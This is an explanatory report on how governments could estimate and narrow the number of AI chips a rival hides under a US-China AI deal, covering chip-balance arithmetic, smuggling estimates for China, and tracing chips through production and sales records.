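# How estimates of hidden AI chips narrow after an AI deal begins: tracing, audits and detection

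## What a covert compute stock is and why a deal must bound it

An AI deal is an agreement between states, chiefly the United States and China, that limits AI development and lets each side check the other. No such deal is in force, but researchers have drafted some, and the two drafts described below would both limit AI by controlling the specialised chips on which AI systems run. The chips that a party reports and opens to checking are its declared stock, and any that it holds but does not report are its covert stock. Neither government can count the other's covert stock directly, so each has to estimate how many chips the other could be hiding undetected. That number would be quite large at the start of a deal, and it falls over the following years if the checking works.

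### Why the drafts target chips

Training a large AI model takes algorithms, data and compute, meaning the processing power of AI chips. Algorithms and data are files, which a party could copy onto disks that no inspector would find. Chips are harder to hide because somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them.

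AI chips also come from only a few firms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the other draft, names Nvidia and Huawei as designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as manufacturers. All these firms are in the United States, China or places where one of the two has heavy influence. This advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen.

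A recent chip can do several times the work of an older one, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). A stock's H100e is the number of Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022, that would have the same processing performance. A thousand chips that each run at half the speed of an H100 count as 500 H100e. The unit measures arithmetic speed but leaves out memory and the links between chips, which largely determine how well thousands of chips work together on one model. Two stocks of 10,000 H100e can therefore differ a good deal in what their owners can train.

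### Declared stock, covert stock and the upper limit

A party can build a covert stock by leaving chips off its first declaration, by later buying or making chips outside the controls, or by diversion, which means moving chips away from their recorded holders or locations. Forbidden training on declared chips is a separate kind of cheating, because inspectors know where those chips are and have to work out what the chips are computing.

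The basic tool for estimating a covert stock is the chip balance:

*chips unaccounted for = chips acquired − chips scrapped − chips located*

The result differs from the covert stock because some missing chips burned out without anyone recording it, and private dealers may have smuggled others without their government's knowledge. Every term on the right also carries an error, especially the number acquired, which the other side has to estimate from outside.

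Suppose a party declares 3 million H100e and inspectors find every one. The other side's analysts think the party acquired between 2.9 and 3.5 million and scrapped almost none, with a 5% chance that the true figure is above that range. A covert stock cannot be negative, so they estimate it at between zero and 500,000 H100e, with 500,000 as the upper limit at 95% confidence. A year later, better sales records lower the top of their acquisition estimate to 3.15 million, and the upper limit on the covert stock falls to 150,000. No chips moved during that year, and "narrowing" here means only that the analysts know more.

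The bottom of the range normally stays at zero, since an honest party would also produce good records and clean inspections. An upper limit means little without its confidence level, because a government that requires 99% confidence will get a higher limit from the same evidence than one that accepts less. The limit can also rise if inspectors find a hidden data hall, because they then have reason to suspect others.

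### Two drafts of a deal

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group recommends the plan but says it does not expect events to follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

In the deal Astral Codex Ten describes, the two governments first take joint control of new chips. They order designers and factories to ship only to licensed customers, and both send auditors to check. They also trace the chips that already exist. Then they move all the chips, old and new, into licensed data centres called "whitesites", where the other side's auditors can come in and monitoring equipment shows what the chips are doing. That equipment would need another one to two years of work. AI companies continue training inside the whitesites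 under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise in step, and they publish their research. The planners estimate that 1.5% of all chips will escape, which is one reason they want to finish the deal's work within a decade or so.

MIRI's draft is stricter. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until somebody knows how to build it safely. The draft bans training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Parties must register every cluster with more processing power than 16 H100 chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips through intelligence, police and supply-chain work, track new ones from the factory, and check whether the chips are running existing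 models or training new ones. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for any of this does not yet exist.

### How small a covert stock must be ruled out

The number of hidden chips needed to break a deal depends on the size of training run it forbids. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. The table gives the hidden stock that would complete one run of each size, assuming that chips achieve half that rate in practice. Scher and colleagues assume the same utilisation when they price training runs.

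| Training run | H100e needed to finish in one year | H100e needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (MIRI's draft requires approval above this) | under 1 | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's draft forbids anything above this) | 63 | 250 |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (estimate for DeepSeek-R1) | 250 | 1,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP (a looser limit, for comparison) | 6,300 | 25,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP (looser still) | 63,000 | 250,000 |

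A real project would need more than this, since developers use a lot of compute on experiments before the final run. A project that took several years could use fewer chips.

If the other side can account for the chips of the party with 3 million H100e to within 1%, it can rule out a covert stock much above 30,000 H100e. That is enough to exclude a 10^27 FLOP run within a year, but not a 10^26 FLOP run. To exclude a 10^24 FLOP run by counting, inspectors would have to account for all but 63 chips, or about 0.002% of the total, and it is hard to believe that any inspectorate could do that. Frontier development does take thousands of chips, but breaking a limit set this far below the frontier takes far fewer.

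Scher and colleagues argue that the training limit should err on the low side because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B both took somewhat more than 10^24 FLOP, and neither is a superintelligence. A party could therefore exceed the limit without yet threatening anyone, and the gap between the limit and the dangerous scale is the safety margin. For chips that the count misses, the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and the ban on research.

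The absolute covert stock is the number of hidden H100e, and the relative covert stock is that number as a share of the world's compute. The dangerous stock is the number of H100e a cheater would need to build something that upsets the balance between the parties. An upper limit on the absolute stock is useful only if it stays below the dangerous stock.

A covert compute stock can shrink as a share of the world's compute and still become more dangerous. Suppose the stock stays at 50,000 H100e while the world's compute doubles each year from 50 million. In two years the hidden share falls from 0.1% to 0.025%. But if a dangerous project needs 200,000 H100e at the start and better algorithms halve that requirement every year, then after two years it needs only the 50,000 that the cheating party already has. These figures are invented, but Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models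 trained with a given amount of compute rises rapidly over time. Astral Codex Ten argues that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, no deal between parties that distrust each other can hold, because anyone might be hiding a few machines.

How fast the dangerous stock falls depends partly on the deal. MIRI's research ban is meant to slow the fall. Plan A has companies publish their research, which a covert project could also read. But under Plan A the monitored companies also keep advancing with far more compute, so a cheat with a tiny share of the world's chips would probably trail them for years, which makes the relative size of its stock useful for a government to know. Under MIRI's halt, the legal frontier doesn't move, so a covert project only has to pass a fixed level of capability, and the absolute size of its stock matters more.

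### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

No agreement between states limits AI compute today, and none of the topics officials have described for the current talks would lead to such a limit.

The talks are a few months old. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The discussion did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described an exchange during the same round of trade consultations as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, they agreed to hold the dialogue regularly. The White House named it the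 "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China described it more plainly as a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on people close to the negotiations, listed as topics for the November round a shared grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for more countries in the discussion. Bessent's list, in a 10 November speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), had tests of advanced models before release, human control, and the alert channel. Neither list includes a count of anyone's chips.

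Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains that pledge, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's word for AI in general.

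Both governments confirmed that the dialogue promised for November would take place on the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day.

Two other arrangements are easy to mistake for a compute deal. One is the accord between the White House and leading American AI companies. It gives the companies until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls and convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* lists no cap on compute among the commitments, and China is not a party. The other is the US export controls that bar Chinese buyers from the best Nvidia chips. Washington imposes them alone, and they give American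 inspectors no right to count chips in China. Smugglers have had every reason to evade these controls, and the traces they leave are some of the best evidence of how diversion works in practice.

### Tracing, audits and detection

If the two governments signed a deal, three processes would lower the upper limit. Tracing uses factory and sales records to follow chips to wherever they ended up. It reduces the number of chips unaccounted for, mainly by settling how many the party acquired, but it can follow chips only as far as the records go.

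Audits are inspections and technical checks at declared sites. They reduce doubt about whether the declared chips exist and are still there a year later. Between visits, location checks, in which a chip proves roughly where it is, could provide some of the same assurance. Audits give no direct information about undeclared buildings.

Detection is the search for such buildings, and it reduces the chance that a covert project exists and has gone unnoticed. It is measured by the detection rate, the rate per year at which an existing covert project would be found. At a constant rate of 0.3 a year, a project has about a 22% chance of lasting five years in secret, so five years without a discovery would be some evidence that no project exists. It would be much stronger evidence against a hall of 100,000 chips, with its power lines and cooling plant, than against 63 chips in a basement.

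## What outside estimates show before a deal begins

Until a deal gives inspectors the right to count chips, research on smuggling is the nearest substitute for a count. Restricted chips have kept reaching China since American export controls began in October 2022, and several groups have tried to estimate how many. Smuggling a chip breaks American export rules, but China would not necessarily hide that chip from a deal's inspectors. The smuggling estimates are still a good guide to how much outsiders can learn without inspection rights.

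Outside researchers have little evidence to work from. Grunewald and Fist (2025) explain why in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The American agency that enforces export controls had six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what it can investigate inside China. Chip companies face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they have little reason to find out where their products end up. In Ukraine, soldiers collected Russian equipment and researchers traced the chips inside it. Nobody does similar work in China, where gathering such data also risks retaliation from the state. Outside researchers therefore rely on indictments, journalism, online adverts and public records.

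### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet, a practice American rules generally allow.

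Smuggling involves diverting chips from a legitimate supply chain and then selling them to users in China. In one case that Grunewald and Fist recount, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company and rented space in a local data centre, so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips in place. Some weeks later the chips went to China. Indictments mostly describe the diversion and journalists in China mostly describe the resale, so Epoch AI used each to make a separate estimate of the total number of smuggled chips.

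It listed twelve alleged cases of diversion, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of the compute. In the larger case, which involves about 141,000 H100e, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The other involves up to 111,000 H100e and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appear to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. The remaining ten cases, one of which involves a college student with six chips, total about 30,000 H100e.

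Courts have not tested most of these allegations. Supermicro's cofounder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million of servers reached China, though it also says that most of the front company's orders went there through brokers. Megaspeed's missing chips may be outside China. Epoch AI therefore counted between half and all of the alleged Supermicro value and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips, then reduced the total for the whole list to about 80% of its value to account for false or exaggerated reports.

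The next step is to allow for undetected smuggling by guessing what share of diverted compute has come to light. Epoch calls this a detection rate, but it is a share of chips, not a rate per year. Epoch's median guess is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote to the same report gives the upper end as 60%. It used tax evasion, of which the authorities catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, of which they catch about 33%, as reference points. It argues that chip smuggling comes to light more often than some other illicit trades because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable, but the estimate still relies on analogy with other crimes.

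The estimate of total diversion depends heavily on this guess. With Supermicro at three-quarters of its alleged size and Megaspeed at half, the twelve cases come to roughly 190,000 H100e, and discounting that to 80% leaves about 153,000. If that is a quarter of all diversion, the total is about 610,000, fairly close to the median of 530,000 from Epoch's full simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and records the spread of results. If it is a tenth, the total is 1.5 million, and if it is 80%, the total is 190,000. The simulation's 90% range for diversion is 180,000 to 1.6 million, and uncertainty about this share, which nobody has measured, explains nearly all of that range's width.

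The resale side multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that don't pass through any seller reporters could find. The table gives the main inputs to both sides.

| Input | Range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Share of diversion that has come to light | 10% to 80% | 8 |
| Accuracy of reported cases | 61% to 94% | 1.5 |
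| Sellers in China, 2024 | 38 to 150 | 4 |
| Sellers in China, 2025 | 20 to 200 | 10 |
| Chips sold per seller per year | 204 to 12,000 | 59 |
| Share of chips that pass through visible sellers | 57% to 96% | 1.7 |

The estimate of sales per seller has a 59-fold spread, but part of that spread cancels out when the model adds up dozens of sellers. How much cancels depends on whether sellers' volumes rise and fall together. Nearly all of it would cancel if sellers were independent, and none would if they all shared one unknown average. Epoch AI assumed a case in between, with both market-wide and individual variation, and got a median of about 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

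The group got its headline figure by averaging random draws from the two sides, with more weight on diversion. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the result, and the combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either side alone. The narrowing is fair if the errors on the two sides are unrelated, but they probably aren't entirely. Several cases appear in both lists, and some of the Supermicro servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may be the same ones that prosecutors later described. A cautious reader could reasonably take the full range, 180,000 to 2.3 million, as a better statement of what outsiders knew.

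### Why the CNAS figure looks so much lower

In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist's CNAS report gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips, less than a quarter of Epoch's number. Most of the gap is because the CNAS figure covers only 2024, while Epoch's runs to the end of 2025, and because CNAS counted chips while Epoch counted H100e. The difference in units matters more each year because smugglers have moved on to Nvidia's B200, which does about two and a half times the work of an H100.

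Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with 136,000 in its reading of the CNAS model. The gap is wider in H100e, at 159,000 compared with 103,000, because Epoch assumed that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s. The CNAS range of 13,000 to 599,000 H100e contains Epoch's range of 64,000 to 419,000. About 480,000 of Epoch's total is from 2025. That year the US also restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

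Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS, including the range for sellers in 2024. Grunewald and Fist started with Wall Street Journal reporters' count of about 70 sellers advertising banned chips, which roughly matched their own search of Chinese marketplaces, and assumed the true number could be as low as half or as high as double that. They took a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month per seller from press reports of orders. They also modelled a second route, in which cloud companies in Southeast Asia order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass on a large part of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and about a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. If the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations are even half true, Grunewald and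 Fist underestimated the role of large front companies.

Outside estimates have mostly risen. In October 2023 the same two authors thought there was an even chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, about a tenth of their later estimate for that year. An earlier Epoch AI article described tens of thousands of smuggled chips. Some of the rise is growth in smuggling and some is the discovery of smuggling that had already happened, and outsiders can't cleanly separate the two.

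### Two counts of all the compute China can use

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles from a newsletter on China and technology, estimated China's total compute in spring 2026. Aqib Zakaria counted supply, and Nick Corvino worked backwards from demand. They compared results only after both had finished, and each had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

The supply count adds four categories:

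| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese users rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases have the tightest range because the sellers are public companies that file accounts. The smuggling figure adds a simulated estimate for 2025 to the CNAS median for 2024. It is fragile, since the Supermicro indictment alone raised the 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The count also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, so it is closer to the number of chips acquired than to the number still working.

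More than a third of the 2.8 million H100e total is in other countries, on rented chips, which leaves about 1.8 million H100e inside China's borders. Under an AI deal, either their owners or the states hosting them would declare the rented chips.

ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate starts with the work that Chinese AI systems do. Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses of finished models keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e. Training takes roughly 298 million chip-hours a year, which requires another 128,000 if training clusters run for about four months of the year at 80% utilization. Together, these uses need at least about 558,000 H100e. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are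 busy at any moment, because the rest are in transit, being installed, waiting between training runs or held in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total of about 2.8 million H100e.

That last division, by 20%, multiplies the result by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and the range that other analysts use. At 30% the answer would be 1.9 million and at 10% it would be 5.6 million, so Corvino's method could have matched nearly any total Zakaria was likely to find. The two totals also describe slightly different things, because Corvino's 20% is a share of chips that China has bought, while a million of Zakaria's H100e are chips that Chinese firms rent. The match on 2.8 million is mostly luck. The authors claim confidence only within an order of magnitude, and warn that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

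A demand count can also miss a covert stock, because it infers chips from work that outsiders can see, and a secret training project would produce no visible users or published models. Corvino put surveillance, military-related and industrial uses at 45,000 H100e, said he trusted that figure least, and noted that military use leaves almost no public trace.

Outsiders can estimate computing capacity much better when the owner discloses something about it, as an American case shows. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its computing, 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025. From that, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from the company's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. The top of the main range is less than twice the bottom, compared with more than five times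 for smuggled chips in China. Because the two methods start from different disclosures and agree this closely, they are much stronger evidence than ChinaTalk's pair. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to hide its compute, and a government running a covert project would have one.

### What public records turn up without a model

Outside estimates can avoid models by counting only chips named in documents. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, did this in September 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. In trade records, it also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

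At roughly $31,000 a chip, the average in the Supermicro case, the shipments would hold about 430 chips. Adding the 56 gives fewer than 500, or about one in a thousand of the 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it searched a short window and counted only chips that a document named. The way restricted chips are sold also makes them harder to count. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), they are often part of large orders that cover many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products handle many of the sales.

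Larger searches have the same low yield. For a New York Times investigation in 2024, C4ADS went through more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed over 3,800 military and government records and traced 374 companies involved in the purchases. The publisher, WireScreen, sells business data, so it has an interest in showing what such records can reveal. Searches like these can prove that a buyer has chips and help investigators decide whom to look at next, but they provide very little information about the total number of chips.

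National trade statistics capture more because they include shipments that no document describes in detail. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' figures for the same trade can also differ for ordinary reasons, such as goods in transit that one country doesn't count as its own exports, so the gap supports large-scale smuggling without proving the amount. The gap is over two hundred times the value of the shipments that C4ADS could identify individually.

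Estimates of China's share of AI compute depend as much on what they include as on the evidence they use. Epoch AI put Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI chips at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. In October 2026 it estimated from customs data that about 10% of all AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's total would be 14% with chips rented abroad included. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque.

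### Smuggled chips and covert chips

None of these figures, including the 660,000, is an estimate of how many chips China would hide under a deal. Smuggling breaks an American rule about who may buy a chip, while a covert stock consists of the chips a government leaves out of its declaration. China could declare smuggled chips, and it could hide chips that were never smuggled.

China could declare its smuggled chips on the first day of a deal. Its government could easily find many of them, because selling such chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, and sellers advertise them online. Some buyers are arms of the state. C4ADS found a contract for four Nvidia A100s that went to an institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. If the Malaysian gap does consist of smuggled servers, Chinese customs recorded their arrival. The companies that own the chips would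 also have a motive to declare them if, as in Plan A, only chips in licensed data centres could operate openly. They might hold back for fear of American prosecution, so a deal would probably need an amnesty for past smuggling.

A covert stock could also consist of chips that nobody smuggled. China could fail to declare some of the chips made by Huawei and other domestic firms, or H20s that it bought legally. If it declared every smuggled chip but hid a tenth of its domestically made compute, its covert stock would be about 90,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's count, and even a perfect estimate of smuggling would not reveal it. Smuggling estimates would not help Beijing find an American covert stock, which would almost certainly consist of lawfully bought chips. Analysts there would have to look for it in a much larger total. Public data on that total are decent but far from exact. In April 2026,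 Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded a correction of about 1 million H100e after the group had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. That correction is larger than Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China.

Smuggled chips would still be attractive to hide. The American side has no record of their sale to China, and because each chip is powerful, fewer need to be hidden. Hiding 100,000 H100e means hiding about 40,000 B200s or about 130,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that the Huawei chips would also fall further behind Nvidia's in large training runs than their H100e ratings suggest. But Nvidia would not service smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can keep large clusters of them running.

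Smuggling estimates are the least certain part of the number of chips acquired, which goes into the chip balance when a deal begins. Suppose China declared 1.8 million H100e, exactly ChinaTalk's median for compute inside the country, and inspectors found every declared chip. Even if the counts of legal purchases and domestic production were exact, which they are not, the 90% range for smuggled chips would still reach about 890,000 H100e above its median. American analysts would have to accept that figure as their upper limit on the covert stock at 95% confidence. It is fourteen times the stock needed for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in one year. Analysts could not tell from outside estimates whether China had hidden that many chips or none.

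## Tracing chips through production and sales records

Outside estimates of how many chips a country has are wide mainly because analysts cannot see the records of the companies that made and sold the chips. An AI deal would open at least some of those records to the other side's auditors. Analysts could then replace their estimates with a list of shipments and buyers that can be checked.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, repeats a consulting firm's claim that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and its parent company have about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. The firm relied on anonymous industry sources. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model mentions only H800s. The United States never allowed sales of the H100 to China, but Nvidia legally sold the other three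 models there at various times. With the sales records of Nvidia and its distributors, an auditor could probably check the numbers for those three models in a few weeks. The H100s would not appear in any sale to China, so the auditor would have to look for them under other buyers' names.

Without such access, outsiders cannot count the legal sales precisely. CSIS had no exact figures for the year in which Nvidia freely sold H800s and the similar A800 in China, only the company's disclosed revenue from China of more than $9 billion. That sum includes chips that few people use for AI, and Nvidia assigns revenue to countries by customers' billing location, which may differ from where the chips go.

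### The records each step leaves

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it, and each keeps records to get paid and honour warranties. A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of a design onto a wafer, a disc of silicon, and cuts it into dies, the rectangles that do the computing. A packaging plant joins one or more working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data. A server maker installs the finished chips, often eight to a machine, and sells the machines to an owner or a reseller. The table lists what auditors could ask for at each step and how a dishonest party might hide chips from them.

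| Step | Record | How a chip could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Fab's count of wafers for each design and customer | One company orders on behalf of another |
| Die | Test results for the dies on each wafer | Somebody writes off working dies as faulty |
| Memory | Memory maker's sales by customer | A buyer stockpiles memory before the deal |
| Packaging | Serial numbers of finished chips | An undeclared plant packages the missing dies |
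| Server | List of chips in each server, and the buyer | The buyer is a front company |
| Resale | Invoices and delivery addresses | The reseller falsifies or loses them |
| Owner | Register of equipment and its location | The owner omits chips or lists them as scrapped |

Auditors' best protection against false entries is that several companies count the same chips. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large dies, and reports that 65% of the dies work, which makes 390,000. If 70% really work, 30,000 good dies are missing from the records. If each is as fast as an H100, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. But whoever holds the dies also needs memory and a packaging plant. If the memory makers sold stacks for only 390,000 chips, the extra dies are useless until their holder finds more memory. Two of the biggest memory makers,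 Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, so neither the US nor China could easily get their records altered.

Counting dies does not always show which product they became. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia made the A800 for China by blowing electrical fuses on finished A100s, which slowed the links between chips but did not change their processing speed. The two chips therefore count the same in H100e, although a large cluster of A100s would train AI models better. Auditors measuring training capacity would also need the factory's fuse settings.

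Guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, is a fair model for the records sellers could keep after chips leave the factory. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends that sellers record the customer's name, address and line of business, the location of its parent company, the addresses where the chips will be delivered and installed, and whether the customer will use them, stock them, rent out their computing power or resell them. If the customer plans to resell, the seller should also get the next buyer's name and address. The guidance lists warning signs too, such as a buyer that first ordered AI chips after the controls began, or a data centre that can't confirm it has the power and cooling to run them. But it is only advice on good practice, and sellers outside American jurisdiction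 have little reason to follow it.

Plan A's licensing system would require record-keeping, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a reply to critics of the plan, compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and pharmacies enter each sale in a database. It argues that chip factories should be easier to supervise because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. The comparison is persuasive about the burden on industry, which is the article's concern, but less reassuring about leaks, since many prescription pills still reach people without a prescription.

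### Adding up the chip balance

Auditors would bring these records together in the chip balance. If H stands for the chips unaccounted for, A for those acquired, R for those scrapped and L for those located, then

*H = A − R − L*

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in millions of H100e. Let A = 10.0 ± 0.5, R = 0.8 ± 0.3 and L = 9.0 ± 0.1. The figure after each ± is one standard deviation, meaning that the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within that distance of the estimate. The best estimate of H is 10.0 − 0.8 − 9.0 = 0.2. A mistake in any of the three numbers carries over into H, but independent mistakes partly cancel, so statisticians add their squares and take the square root:

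*error in H = √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = √0.35 ≈ 0.59*

If the errors are normally distributed, there is a 95% chance that the true value is less than 1.645 standard deviations above the estimate. The upper limit is therefore 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.59, or about 1.17 million H100e. Even after inspectors have found nine million H100e, their government cannot rule out a hidden stock more than eighteen times the size needed to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in one year.

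The table shows how the limit falls as the auditors improve each number, with everything in millions of H100e.

| What has improved | Error in A | Error in R | Error in L | Error in H | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Only the count of located chips, now perfect | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| Only the acquisition records | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
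| Acquisition and scrapping records | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The least certain number affects the limit most, because squaring the errors makes a large one count for far more than a small one. Better acquisition records would lower the limit by about 430,000 H100e, while a perfect count of declared chips would lower it by only about 14,000. Once the acquisition records are good, the largest error is in the estimate of scrapped chips, so auditors should improve that next. In every row, 200,000 H100e remain unaccounted for, and the limit cannot fall below that number unless auditors find the missing chips or learn what happened to them.

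The square-root rule assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is reasonable for honest mistakes. A cheating government would understate its purchases, overstate its losses and perhaps show inspectors the same chips twice, all of which would make H look smaller than it is. If the errors all push in the same direction like this, they sum to 0.9, and the upper limit in the first row rises to 1.68 million. The simple calculation also gives some weight to impossible negative values of H. Ruling those out, while still treating the errors as unrelated, raises the upper limit to about 1.30 million in the first row and 0.44 million in the last.

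### Where the records are weakest

Records of American-designed chips are probably good until the first sale and get worse after that. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in 2025 that the United States had no effective oversight of where AI chips go after export. It has also recommended that the US Bureau of Industry and Security "maintain visibility into sales of US chips". Resellers are the main difficulty. A server maker can have an accurate invoice for every machine it sold to a front company and still not know who has the machines.

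Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing chips, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, so the record of goods entering Southeast Asia is fairly complete. But C4ADS found an opaque chain of owners behind the company, some of whom may have ties to China. Auditors could do a small chip balance for Megaspeed to get a useful estimate of how many chips are missing, but they could not learn from it which country to search.

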